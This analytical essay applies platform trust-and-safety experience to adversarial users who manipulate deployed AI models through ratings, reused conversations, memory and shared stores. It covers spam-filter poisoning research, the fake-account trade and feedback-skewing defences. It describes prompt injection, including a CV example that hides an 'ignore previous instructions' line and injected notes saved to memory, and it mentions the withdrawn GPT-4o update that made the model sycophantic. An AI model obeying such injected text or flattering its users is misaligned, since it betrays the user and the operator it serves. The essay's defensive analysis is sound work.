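# What platform trust and safety experience teaches about adversarial users shaping deployed models

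## How users change a deployed model, and what trust and safety teams do

Trust and safety is the work of writing rules against abuse of an online service, detecting breaches and acting on them. Email providers, social networks, review sites and wikis have done this work for about two decades, largely because of a small share of their users. An adversarial user uses a service's ordinary functions to make it behave against the interests of its operator or of other users. Examples include a spammer who marks his own messages as "not spam" and a person who joins a crowd in giving one star to a restaurant they have never visited.

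Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants now have to deal with adversarial users too. Many of these products learn from ratings, retrain on conversations, or keep notes from one conversation to the next. The same features that let honest users improve a product also let dishonest users manipulate it. How much of the platforms' experience applies depends on what exactly a user can change, so this section describes that first.

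### Weights and context

A language model is a program that continues text by predicting one token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) at a time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned". A trained model gives "right" a high probability, but "around" and "back" are also plausible. Because the choice involves some randomness, the same question can produce different answers.

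The probabilities come from the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Training runs text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly, millions of times, to improve its predictions. A deployed model is one that a company has put into service. Its weights normally stay fixed until the company releases a new version, and everyone using the same version gets the same weights.

An answer also depends on the context, the text available to the model at that moment: the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any web page, file or saved note the product has added. If a user corrects a chatbot, its next reply usually improves, but only because the correction is now in the context. The improvement is lost when that text is gone, as *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out in its work on learning from logged chats. To make a change last, someone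 has to alter the weights, or save the text and put it back into the context later. Users can influence the weights through ratings and conversations that companies reuse for training, and the saved text through personal memory and stores that many users share.

### Four routes to a lasting change

Ratings change a model through preference tuning, which trains it to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one version. The company gives the model a prompt, scores its responses with several reward signals, and adjusts the model's weights to favour the higher-scoring responses. Each signal is a numerical measure of how good a response is, and different signals might track whether it is correct, safe or liked by users. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can feed into the last of these, and the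 company decides how much they count.

Other methods train on the votes directly. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, while KTO needs only a single answer with a vote up or down. Both methods measure how much more probable an answer has become than it was in a reference copy of the model. DPO widens the gap in this measure between the preferred and rejected answers, and KTO raises it for upvoted answers and lowers it for downvoted ones. Both formulas include the prompt, the answer and the vote, but not who voted or why.

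Users can also influence a model without rating its answers, when the company trains on their conversations. OpenAI trains its models on ChatGPT users' conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, and opting out covers only new conversations. It excludes business customers' data by default. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can send the whole conversation to training even if the user has opted out, so this route overlaps with ratings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks consumers for permission to train on their chats. When someone rates an answer, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* Removing the link protects privacy, but it presumably also makes it harder to check later whether one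 person was behind a run of odd ratings.

A user's next message can also serve as feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method compares the probability of each token in the original answer with and without the complaint in the context. Training then lowers the probability of the tokens that the complaint made less likely, and an insincere complaint would have the same effect.

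All this can happen quickly. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, turns users' reactions to its Composer model into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the new version. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the cycle takes about five hours. The signals are implicit. When the company compares versions, it looks at such things as whether an edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Few companies seem to update their models that fast. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT‑4o in roughly its first year in ChatGPT.

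Personal memory does not change the model's weights. The assistant saves notes about a user, and the product adds the relevant ones to the context of later conversations. When ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024, it saved notes mainly in response to a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. Since April 2025, a background process has also drawn on past chats without such a request, and in June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a more capable version, described in *Dreaming*. Users now have less to do, but also fewer chances to notice what the assistant has saved. They can check a summary page, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that it can leave things out. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that came from it, so to erase information fully, a user has to remove the note, the chat and any file or connected app that holds the same information.

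An assistant that serves a whole team might also keep a shared store of facts and lessons that any member's conversation can add to. In *AIM* (2026), a proposed memory system for several users and agents, a personal preference goes into private memory, while information that a user marks as shared becomes visible to everyone. A false or outdated entry in a shared store reaches people who have never heard of the person who wrote it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, concludes that checking each agent separately for safety is not enough when the problem is in the shared store.

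| Route | Reach | Delay | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings used in preference tuning | Everyone on the new version | Until the next update: hours at Cursor, often months elsewhere | Moderate: the company restores an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and loses the good changes too |
| Conversations reused as training data | Everyone on the new version | Until the next training run | Moderate at first, then hard: later versions may build on the same data |
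| Personal memory | One user | Usually the next conversation | Easy once the user notices, if they also remove the sources |
| Shared store | Everyone with access to the store | The next time an assistant retrieves the entry | Easy if the store records who wrote what; harder if people have already acted on the entry |

The categories in the table are not strictly separate. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, so a change to the weights would affect fewer users. OpenAI may use what ChatGPT remembers about a consumer to improve its models if the relevant setting is on, so one person's memories can contribute to changes in the weights everyone uses. Shared stores look like the most attractive of the four targets for an attacker, because a change to them can affect several people almost immediately. But those people usually belong to one organisation, and the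 attacker needs an account there or some other way in.

### Prompt injection

People with no access to an assistant can still influence it through prompt injection, which is text in a page, file or link that a model wrongly treats as its user's instruction. For example, a recruiter might ask a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling it to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses this case in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* to argue that the problem is hard to fix because a model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, and only predicts the next token from the text so far.

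OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares prompt injection to phishing, with the model in place of the person who gets the fraudulent email. OpenAI trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones and adds monitoring and confirmation steps. David C expects measures like these to reduce the risk but doubts that anything will remove it.

An injected instruction normally lasts only as long as the text containing it stays in the context. But if it gets the assistant to save a note to memory, the outsider's text comes back in later conversations. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, treats this persistence of untrusted input as the core of the problem. ChatGPT's memory can draw on connected apps such as Gmail, so text that an outsider emails to the user could reach it.

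### Four kinds of user

Researchers who train chatbots on public conversations have tended to sort users by the quality of their contributions. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) divides users into those who are engaged, those who are unengaged, and those who are engaged but deliberately malicious. For a trust and safety team, a user's motive is at least as useful to know, because it affects how much effort they will put in and what might make them stop.

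Some users manipulate deployed models to make money. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of fighting abuse at Google, describes spammer groups that reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate so that Gmail's filter would learn to let it through. Others used false feedback to damage a competitor. An attacker might try to get a language model to recommend a product or tell a false story about a company whose shares they hold. Attackers motivated by money should give up when an attack costs more than it earns.

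Users who attack a model for fun want a result they can show their friends. The users who got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist abuse within a day of its launch in 2016 had little else to gain. Making an attack take more effort is less effective against a crowd whose members each spend only a few minutes on it.

Users with a political aim want other people to hold a particular view of an election, a war or a public figure. They may have a government's budget and no need to make a profit, and they often have good reason to hide their identity. Motives can overlap in practice. Bursztein describes a group from the message board 4chan that left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to drive down the CNN app's score in the app stores, and it is hard to say how much they did this for politics and how much for fun.

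Honest users can also mislead a model unintentionally. People like answers that agree with them, and they rate work they can't fully check, especially when the assistant has used tools out of their sight. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) lists both problems, along with deliberate poisoning, as reasons for flawed feedback. Together, millions of sincere ratings like these can make a model flatter its users, as OpenAI found with the GPT‑4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. A shared store can cause similar problems without any ratings. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which an entry that was right for one user spoils an assistant's work for another.

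### Why a false rating looks like any other

Much of computer security consists of keeping people out of systems they have no right to enter, or stopping input from doing things it should never do. In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, someone types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Engineers can reliably prevent this by making the database treat anything entered in the form as data.

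A false rating offers nothing to cure in this sense. In the experiments of Hillel and colleagues, the attacker uses an ordinary account to write a prompt and vote on an answer that the model itself wrote. They call this feedback "malicious but protocol-compliant". It leaves a prompt, an answer and a vote in the log, exactly as if someone had sincerely liked the same wrong answer. A misleading lesson in a shared store is much the same, if the person who wrote it had permission to write there.

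A company that looks at one record at a time often can't tell whether it came from an adversarial user. Any evidence is more likely to come from the record's context, such as an account that is only a day old or forty other accounts casting the same vote within the hour. Platforms have spent years learning to use such evidence, which is the best reason to think they have something to teach companies that run models.

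### The trust and safety cycle

Platform teams work in a loop that begins with a rule. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, describes policies as applying in principle to all content, with services then enforcing them on individual items at scale. Teams detect possible violations through user reports and classifiers, which are programs that sort content into acceptable and suspect. The next step is review. *Trust & Safety Fundamentals*, from the field's professional association, TSPA, notes that people, automated systems or both can do the reviewing, depending on the scale and maturity of both the abuse and the platform's operations.

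If the reviewer finds a breach, the platform imposes a penalty. The options in a map of the process by the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, include limiting the item's spread, removing it, sanctioning the user and alerting the police. The user can appeal. The team measures its performance through audits and publishes some of the figures in a transparency report. It should use what it learns to update the rules and the classifiers.

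This loop was developed for content that people can see, and it suits some of the four routes better than others. An entry in a shared store is quite like a post or a wiki edit. A colleague can come across it, report it and ask for its removal, provided that the system records where it came from. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) proposes a shared memory that keeps such records. The paper does not test how well they support inspection and deletion, and it says a real deployment would still need defences against deliberately misleading contributors. The user is the only person likely to see what is in their personal memory, and they may never look at it.

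Trust and safety methods apply least well to ratings. Other users can't see a thumbs-up, so the company loses the user reports that platforms rely on to detect abuse. A reviewer can judge that the rated answer is wrong but still not know whether the person who liked it was lying or mistaken. The natural penalty is to give the rating less weight or discard it, and the company can do either without telling anyone. This secrecy denies attackers useful information, but it also means that an honest user with unusual tastes could lose their say in how the model develops and never learn that there was a decision to appeal.

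## Spam filters that learn from user reports

Email providers had to deal with dishonest feedback long before chatbot users could rate responses. A spam filter is a classifier that learns from examples of wanted and unwanted mail, and the big webmail services took many of their examples from users' clicks. Spammers could open accounts like anyone else, so the spam filter was probably the first widely deployed model that hostile users helped to train.

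Research on attacking trained models also began with spam. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a message's wording could fool a filter. This kind of attack, called evasion, leaves the filter unchanged. In poisoning, the attacker makes the filter itself worse by getting harmful examples into its training data.

### What Gmail learned from clicks

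*The War Against Spam*, by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, described Gmail's defences in 2007. Two parts of the system relied heavily on the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. One kept a reputation score for each source of mail, such as an IP address or a domain, based on how much spam and legitimate mail came from it, as judged by Gmail's own classifier and by users' clicks. Messages from sources with a very low score went straight to spam. The other part learned new filtering rules from labelled messages. A false "Not Spam" click could therefore help a spammer in two ways, by improving his server's reputation and by teaching the system that messages like his were legitimate.

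The labelling problems that the engineers reported had more to do with honest users. Many people rarely or never used the buttons, and those who did only corrected mistakes. An unreported message in the inbox might be legitimate, or it might be spam that the recipient had ignored. If fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam reported it, and Gmail treated the other copies as legitimate, most of its training examples of that spam would have the wrong label. Legitimate mail wrongly sent to spam was even harder to find, because many people hardly ever looked in their spam folder. Google used rules of thumb to choose which messages to train on, along with methods that can learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones.

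Helping honest users correct the filter could also help spammers. Gmail could have sorted the spam folder by how suspicious each message looked, which would have made wrongly filtered mail easier to find. But spammers regularly sent test messages to see whether they got through, and they could have used the folder's order to see how close each blocked message had come to getting through.

### Spammers vote "not spam"

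By 2009 researchers at Yahoo and elsewhere were warning that spammers could open accounts and use them to train a filter in their own favour. In *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick*, Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009) gave this as one reason why a single filter for all users was hard to build. The next year Microsoft sued a group of alleged spammers for doing this to Hotmail. In *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, Scarrow (2010) wrote that the defendants had opened millions of accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate. According to a Microsoft blog post (2010), the spammers sent a message to accounts they controlled, their workers went into the junk folders and clicked "Not Spam", and once the filter had learned to accept the message, the spammers sent it to everyone else.

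An associate of the main defendant also cited the clicks as proof that people wanted the mail, according to Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010). The defendant had settled an earlier Hotmail lawsuit by agreeing to pay $2 million and stop spamming its users, so if Microsoft's allegations were right, the threat of legal action had not deterred him for long.

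Spammers could also hijack other people's accounts and vote from those. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found 1.1 million accounts that spammers appeared to be using this way. Its detection method wrongly flagged only 0.17% of legitimate accounts. A hijacked account is a harder case than a new one because it has a real owner and often a long, innocent history.

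### Poisoning SpamBayes with 1% of the messages

An attacker can manipulate a spam filter without false labels. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads, using emails that the victim correctly labelled as spam.

In one hypothetical attack, an organisation retrains its spam filter regularly, perhaps once a week, on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can only send email. He can write anything in the body but has little control over the headers, and everything he sends is added to the training data as spam. He wants the filter to reject legitimate mail. If it does this often enough, people will switch it off or keep searching their spam folders, and either way they will see his advertisements.

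SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1, where a high score suggests spam. Leaving aside an adjustment that matters mainly for rare words, the formula amounts to:

score = share of spam containing the word ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

If a word appears in 100 of 10,000 legitimate messages and 5 of 10,000 spam messages, the shares are 1% and 0.05%, so its score is 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.05. The table shows how the score changes when an attacker sends more spam containing the word.

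| Planted messages | Legitimate mail with the word | Spam with the word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 of 10,000 | 5 of 10,000 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 100 of 10,000 | 105 of 10,100 | 0.51 |
| 200 | 100 of 10,000 | 205 of 10,200 | 0.67 |

A hundred planted messages are only about 0.5% of the training data, but they multiply the word's score by ten. To judge a new message, SpamBayes combines the scores of up to 150 of its words, choosing those furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. So the first hundred planted messages stop the word from counting as evidence that a message is legitimate, and the second hundred turn it into evidence of spam. SpamBayes labels a message as spam if the combined score is above 0.9, legitimate if it is 0.15 or lower, and "unsure" if it is in between.

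One planted message can raise the scores of many words at once. Word scores don't affect one another, and raising a word's score never lowers a message's score, so the attacker does best to include every word that might appear in legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues called this a dictionary attack. One version used 98,568 words from an English dictionary, and another used the 90,000 most common words in a collection of Usenet newsgroup posts, which included slang and misspellings.

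They tested the attacks on a public collection of 92,189 emails, many of them from the energy company Enron. With a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, the Usenet version needed only 1% of the messages to make SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, an error rate at which most people would be better off without the filter.

The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests, because the planted messages were extremely long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the others combined. A simple limit on the length of training messages would presumably have stopped this version, although the researchers thought an attacker could adapt to such checks. Limits on how much one source can contribute have the same weakness as the 1% figure if they count only messages or reports and ignore how much each one can change the filter.

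In the targeted version, the attacker wants to block a particular message. In the researchers' example, a contractor wants to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid. He sends the customer spam containing the names of competing companies, their products and their employees, and the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. With 300 such messages added to an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the bid changed how the filter classified 60% of the target emails. There were only 20 targets, so the percentage is rough. With 100 messages and half the words guessed, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time. The filter keeps working normally for other mail, so the customer has little reason to suspect anything.

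### Two defences and their limits

Nelson and colleagues tried two ways of protecting the filter. One, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the filter learns from it. The defender trains one small filter on 20 randomly chosen messages and another on the same 20 plus the message being tested, then compares how many mistakes they make on 50 other messages with known labels. The defender does this five times with different samples and discards the message if it made the filter much worse on average.

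Each dictionary attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages that the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between the two caught every attack message and flagged none of the 120 ordinary ones. But each attack message contained much of the English language and was one of only 21 training examples, so its effect was unusually easy to see. An attacker who spread the harm over many shorter messages might well have stayed below the cut-off.

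RONI failed against the targeted attack because the attack affected how the filter would classify an email that hadn't arrived yet, and the 50 test messages might not have included anything like it. A test can only detect harm to the kinds of messages it contains, and a good attacker will try to target other kinds.

The other defence left the poisoned messages in the training data and moved the cut-offs between legitimate, unsure and spam. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail. The researchers trained a filter on half the data and used the other half to choose new cut-offs. Legitimate mail never ended up as spam, and only a moderate amount became "unsure". However, almost all the spam also became "unsure", even when the attack was just 1% of the inbox, so the user would have to sort most of the spam by hand.

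### Attacks on Gmail and on CNN's app

Bursztein named two kinds of false feedback that Google saw in practice. Model skewing is false feedback that moves a classifier's boundary between good and bad content in the attacker's favour, as the Hotmail clicks were meant to do. Feedback weaponisation is the use of reports or ratings to get innocent users or content penalised.

Gmail faced at least four large attempts at model skewing between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein writes that Google regularly sees such attempts from some of the most advanced spammer groups. He gives no figures for how many false "not spam" reports the groups sent or how much extra spam got through, so his account is better evidence that professional spammers thought the method worth trying than that it worked.

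His example of feedback weaponisation is the campaign against CNN's app, which began on 5 July 2017 with a 4chan thread called "Operation: Mobile Assault". Within nine hours the app had received more than 2,000 one-star reviews, according to Digiday's *CNN's mobile app is under siege from Trump supporters*. Its overall rating fell to one star. On 10 July CNN released an update that reset the count in Apple's store, but the organisers noticed and called for more one-star reviews. Over 95% of the new version's reviews gave it one star.

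Google helped CNN look for spam among the reviews, but it could not treat every hostile one as fake. Many of the reviewers seem to have been real people who sincerely disliked CNN, and accusing an app of spreading fake news did not break Google Play's rules. Google (2018) later listed ratings meant to manipulate an app's average, up or down, among the abuses it acts on. In 2025 it blocked 160 million spam ratings and reviews on Google Play. Google estimates that it also prevented an average loss of half a star for apps targeted by "review bombing", a sudden flood of hostile reviews.

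### Bursztein's safeguards

Bursztein recommends that no small group of users or IP addresses be able to supply a large fraction of the training data. A company can cap the number of examples from each user, or give less weight to each further report from the same person. For example, if someone's second report counts for half as much as the first, the third for a third and so on, 1,000 reports from one account count as about seven and a half, while single reports from 1,000 accounts count in full. Such limits create demand for extra accounts, and Bursztein blames the industry's use of these limits for much of the growth of black markets in accounts.

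The next precaution is to compare each newly trained classifier with the previous version. In a dark launch, the new version runs on live traffic without affecting anyone, and engineers check where its classifications differ from the old version's. They can also try it on a small fraction of users or run it on past traffic. If the new version accepts far more mail from one network than the old one did, they can find out why before releasing it.

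Such a comparison shows that something has changed, but the change may be an improvement. Bursztein therefore also recommends a golden set, a curated set of test cases that a new version must handle correctly before release. It should include known attacks as well as ordinary mail. Like RONI, it can miss attacks that damage the filter's handling of messages outside the test set.

His main advice against feedback weaponisation is to avoid letting reports trigger penalties directly. The company should first judge whether the feedback is authentic and combine it with other evidence. It also should not assume that whoever seems to benefit from fake feedback is responsible for it. Google has seen attackers add fake likes to innocent people's content, either to get those people punished or to hide which content the attackers were really promoting.

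### Gmail's defences since 2018

Gmail still learns from its users. Kumaran, in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, calls their feedback "key" to the filtering process, alongside signals such as the sender's IP address, domain and authentication. Ramírez (2026), in *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios*, reports from an interview with Google's head of trust and safety that the company blocks more than 100 million phishing attempts a day.

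Much of what Google has announced concerns evasion. In 2023 it replaced the part of Gmail's spam classifier that turns text into numbers with RETVec, which copes better with invisible characters and letters swapped for lookalikes. According to Google (2023), this raised the spam detection rate by 38% and cut by 19.4% the rate at which legitimate mail was marked as spam. These are big improvements, but the figures don't measure whether Gmail is any better at resisting false reports.

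Wen (2024) reports in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that a language model Google added in 2024 blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as many user-reported messages a day. A company that can examine the reported messages itself has less need to rely on users' judgment. Wen doesn't explain what happens when the model's classification conflicts with a user's report.

Google's published rules link spam reports quite closely to penalties for bulk senders, who send about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. In its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Google tells them to keep the share of mail that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Delivery gets worse as the rate rises. For a sender with 5,000 messages a day, 0.3% is 15 reports, which a competitor could in principle produce by signing up 15 accounts for a newsletter and reporting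 each message as spam. Google may well discount suspicious reports before it calculates the rate, but the FAQ doesn't mention this.

A sender who thinks Gmail is wrongly treating its mail as spam can ask for "mitigation", which temporarily switches off the signals responsible. But Google's *Sender Contact Form* excludes senders with a user-reported spam rate above 0.3% until the rate has stayed below that for seven days in a row. The appeal could therefore help a sender the classifier has misjudged, but it would do little for one targeted by false reports, at least while the reports kept coming.

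### Which safeguards need a right answer

Careful people can agree on whether most emails are spam. According to Virus Bulletin (2006), the creators of the email collection that Nelson and colleagues later used produced its "gold standard" labels by running several existing filters and asking people to decide where the filters disagreed. Labelling chatbot conversations this way would be much harder. Some requests, such as a sum or a program that has to pass its tests, have answers that anyone can check, but for other requests reasonable people want different things. For example, they differ on how frankly a chatbot should criticise a user's poem.

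RONI and the golden set work by counting mistakes, so they depend on having right answers. Chatbot companies can use them for facts, code and clear safety rules, but a model could pass every such test and still have learned to flatter people. Comparing a new version with the previous one depends on right answers less directly. Two versions of a spam filter agree about most messages, so disagreements are easy to spot, whereas two versions of a chatbot will word almost every answer differently even if nobody has attacked them. Someone has to decide which differences matter before the company can learn much from release testing.

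A company can limit each user's contribution without knowing which feedback is correct, but it must be able to tell which feedback comes from the same person. A company that removes user IDs before training, as Anthropic does, would have to apply the limit first. The same spam email reaches thousands of people, so honest reports can outweigh dishonest ones. Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor simulated a system that trusts some reporters more than others, and could keep the damage within reasonable limits unless the attacker held most of the accounts. Chatbots largely lack this advantage because an answer often goes to only one person, whose vote may be the only one it gets.

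The rule that user reports should not directly trigger penalties also applies to models that learn from user ratings, because it concerns whether the feedback is authentic. It is harder to follow when there is no right answer, because the reviewer has less to check. A reviewer can usually tell whether a spam report was fair by opening the email, but opening a joke that a user rated thumbs-down reveals little about whether the rating was fair.

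Google defined spam as anything the user doesn't want, but some people want the newsletters that others report, so no single label for those emails is right for everyone. Attenberg and colleagues therefore trained a shared filter and a personal one together. For each word in an email, the system learned one weight for all users and another for the recipient, and added the two. If one user liked emails about Viagra, his personal weights reflected that, while the shared filter still treated the word as a sign of spam. On 3.2 million emails to 400,000 people, the combination left about 30% less spam in inboxes than a shared filter alone. With enough memory, even people who had labelled few or no messages benefited, presumably because other people's unusual tastes no longer distorted the shared weights.

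The combined filter also did better when the researchers randomized the labels from 20% or 40% of the users in another dataset to imitate malicious behaviour. The idea seems promising for chatbots, which could learn that one person likes blunt answers without becoming blunter with everyone. However, real attackers don't vote at random. If thousands of accounts approve of the same thing and few honest users vote on it, the shared part of the system will probably learn it as a common preference.

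## The trade in spam and fake accounts

Attackers who need thousands of accounts can buy them, so few open them by hand. The sellers in turn buy email addresses, phone numbers and solved CAPTCHAs from other specialists. Researchers have studied this trade by placing orders, signing up as workers and, in one case, infiltrating a spam operation. The prices they found give a rough idea of what it would cost to manipulate a system that learns from its users.

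### What spam earns

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how often spam leads to a sale. The researchers studied Storm, a botnet, or network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Some of Storm's machines sent the emails, and others relayed orders from the operators' servers. The researchers infected their own machines to run eight of the relays, then altered the orders passing through so that links in the spam led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites.

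Over 26 days Storm sent about 348 million pharmacy emails with the altered links. Roughly 83 million reached a mail server, where spam filters caught many of them. Excluding automated crawlers, the site had 10,522 visits, and 28 of these reached the purchase page, or one for every 12 million emails sent. The copied site didn't take card details, so nobody paid, but the 28 orders would have come to $2,731.88, or about $8 per million emails.

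Spam-sending services reportedly charged a little under $80 per million emails, so a spammer who hired one would have lost a lot of money, even before sharing the revenue with the pharmacy. Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway, and the researchers suspected that its operators were running the advertising themselves, with few costs beyond programmers' time. They estimated that the whole botnet could bring in about $3.5 million a year this way. They also warned strongly against using their conversion rate in other contexts, and it was based on only 28 orders from one campaign.

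Spamming is profitable as long as the chance of a sale times the profit on it exceeds the cost of sending one more message. A filter that stops half the spam now reaching inboxes roughly halves the revenue without changing the cost of sending. That could make a campaign with a thin margin unprofitable, even though millions of messages still get through.

### Three banks

A spammer also needs a website and a way to take payment. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the supplier that would be hardest to replace. One of the orders they placed involved many suppliers. A botnet sent an advertisement for Viagra linking to a domain registered in Russia. The server that looked up the domain's address was in China, and the website was in Brazil. A bank in Azerbaijan took the payment, and the tablets arrived from Chennai ten days later.

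The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, visited the sites and made more than 100 purchases. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, replica luxury goods and software in the study.

Some other suppliers had large market shares too. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but a spammer who lost a domain could buy another elsewhere, often for less than a dollar. Web hosting was also cheap and plentiful. But opening a merchant account at a new bank took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept this kind of business. The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many sellers changed banks in that time, but only one bank appeared that wasn't already on the list.

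Pressure on banks could work against someone who manipulates a chatbot to sell pills, since he still has to collect his customers' money, but not against someone who wants the chatbot to repeat a political claim and has no customers. Both may need accounts, however, so the price of an account matters for more kinds of attack.

### Paying people to solve CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as a row of distorted letters, meant to be easy for people and hard for computers. Websites use CAPTCHAs to stop programs from opening accounts in bulk, and spammers have responded by paying people to solve them.

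For *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues tested eight CAPTCHA-solving services in 2009 and 2010, sending each a puzzle every five minutes, for several months in most cases. The services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand puzzles. Most got 86–89% right, and the median wait was 14 seconds. The researchers also signed up as workers at two of the sites behind these services, which paid between 50 cents and $1 per thousand. In 2007 workers had earned as much as $10 per thousand, but employers had since moved the work to countries with lower wages. Pay was still low when the security company F5 later tried working for a solving service and earned about 40 cents per thousand, as it reports in *How Cybercriminals Bypass CAPTCHA*.

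Software could hardly compete with such wages. If a program cost $10,000 to write and solved 30% of the puzzles it tried, it would need more than 65 million attempts before it became cheaper than paying people 50 cents per thousand. A website could change its CAPTCHA long before then. This argument is much weaker today because general-purpose AI models can read images, so an attacker no longer has to write a new program for each design.

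The researchers concluded that CAPTCHAs cost a determined attacker money but don't keep him out. Based on the Storm study, they put spam revenue at about $0.00001 per message. If a CAPTCHA costs $0.001 to solve, a spammer has to send about 100 messages from a new email account to break even. The email provider can therefore save more expensive and annoying checks, such as phone verification, for accounts that are getting close to that point. If it closes an account before then, the spammer loses money on it.

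### What happened when Twitter purged the sellers' stock

Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission (*Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, 2013). The median price was 4 cents per account, and 90% of the orders arrived within three days. To make the accounts look unrelated, the sellers had registered 79% of them from separate IP addresses, using thousands of computers around the world that appeared to be hijacked.

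Many sellers kept accounts in stock for weeks or months, and some advertised the accounts' age, because Twitter needed stronger evidence to suspend an older account. An attacker can avoid a company's suspicion of new accounts by buying an old one, or by registering his own and waiting, though new accounts may well deserve less trust.

Checks at sign-up raised the price of fake accounts. Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand on average, compared with $30 for those without. Phone checks seemed to raise prices much more. Sellers advertised phone-verified Facebook accounts at 45 cents to $1.50 each and unverified ones at 10 cents, although the researchers didn't buy any of these and some of the offers may have been scams.

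Near the end of the study, the researchers used patterns in the purchased accounts to find others from the same sellers, and Twitter suspended an estimated 95% of the sellers' accounts. The researchers immediately ordered 14,067 more accounts, and 90% were already suspended when they arrived. One seller complained that every seller had lost their stock. Two weeks later, the share suspended on arrival had fallen to 54%, because the sellers had begun registering new accounts.

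The sellers' prices barely changed after the purge, but buyers had to buy more accounts to get one that worked. At 4 cents each, with only one in ten working, a usable account cost 40 cents. On these figures, the purge made usable accounts up to ten times as expensive, but two weeks later one cost about 9 cents. Some sellers replaced dead accounts, so they would have borne part of the increase themselves. For a lasting effect, Thomas and colleagues recommended catching fraudulent accounts as they are registered.

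### The price of a phone number

Many services now text a code to anyone who opens an account. Sellers get round this with "SIM farms", which hold thousands of SIM cards and receive codes for whoever pays. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a paper published in Science in December 2025, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

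Prices vary widely by country. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 26 cents in the US, 10 cents in the UK and 8 cents in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. They think regulating SIM cards could discourage manipulation elsewhere. The UK passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025.

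A verification doesn't always produce a working account. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but platforms can often recognise and block them, while a number from a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's.

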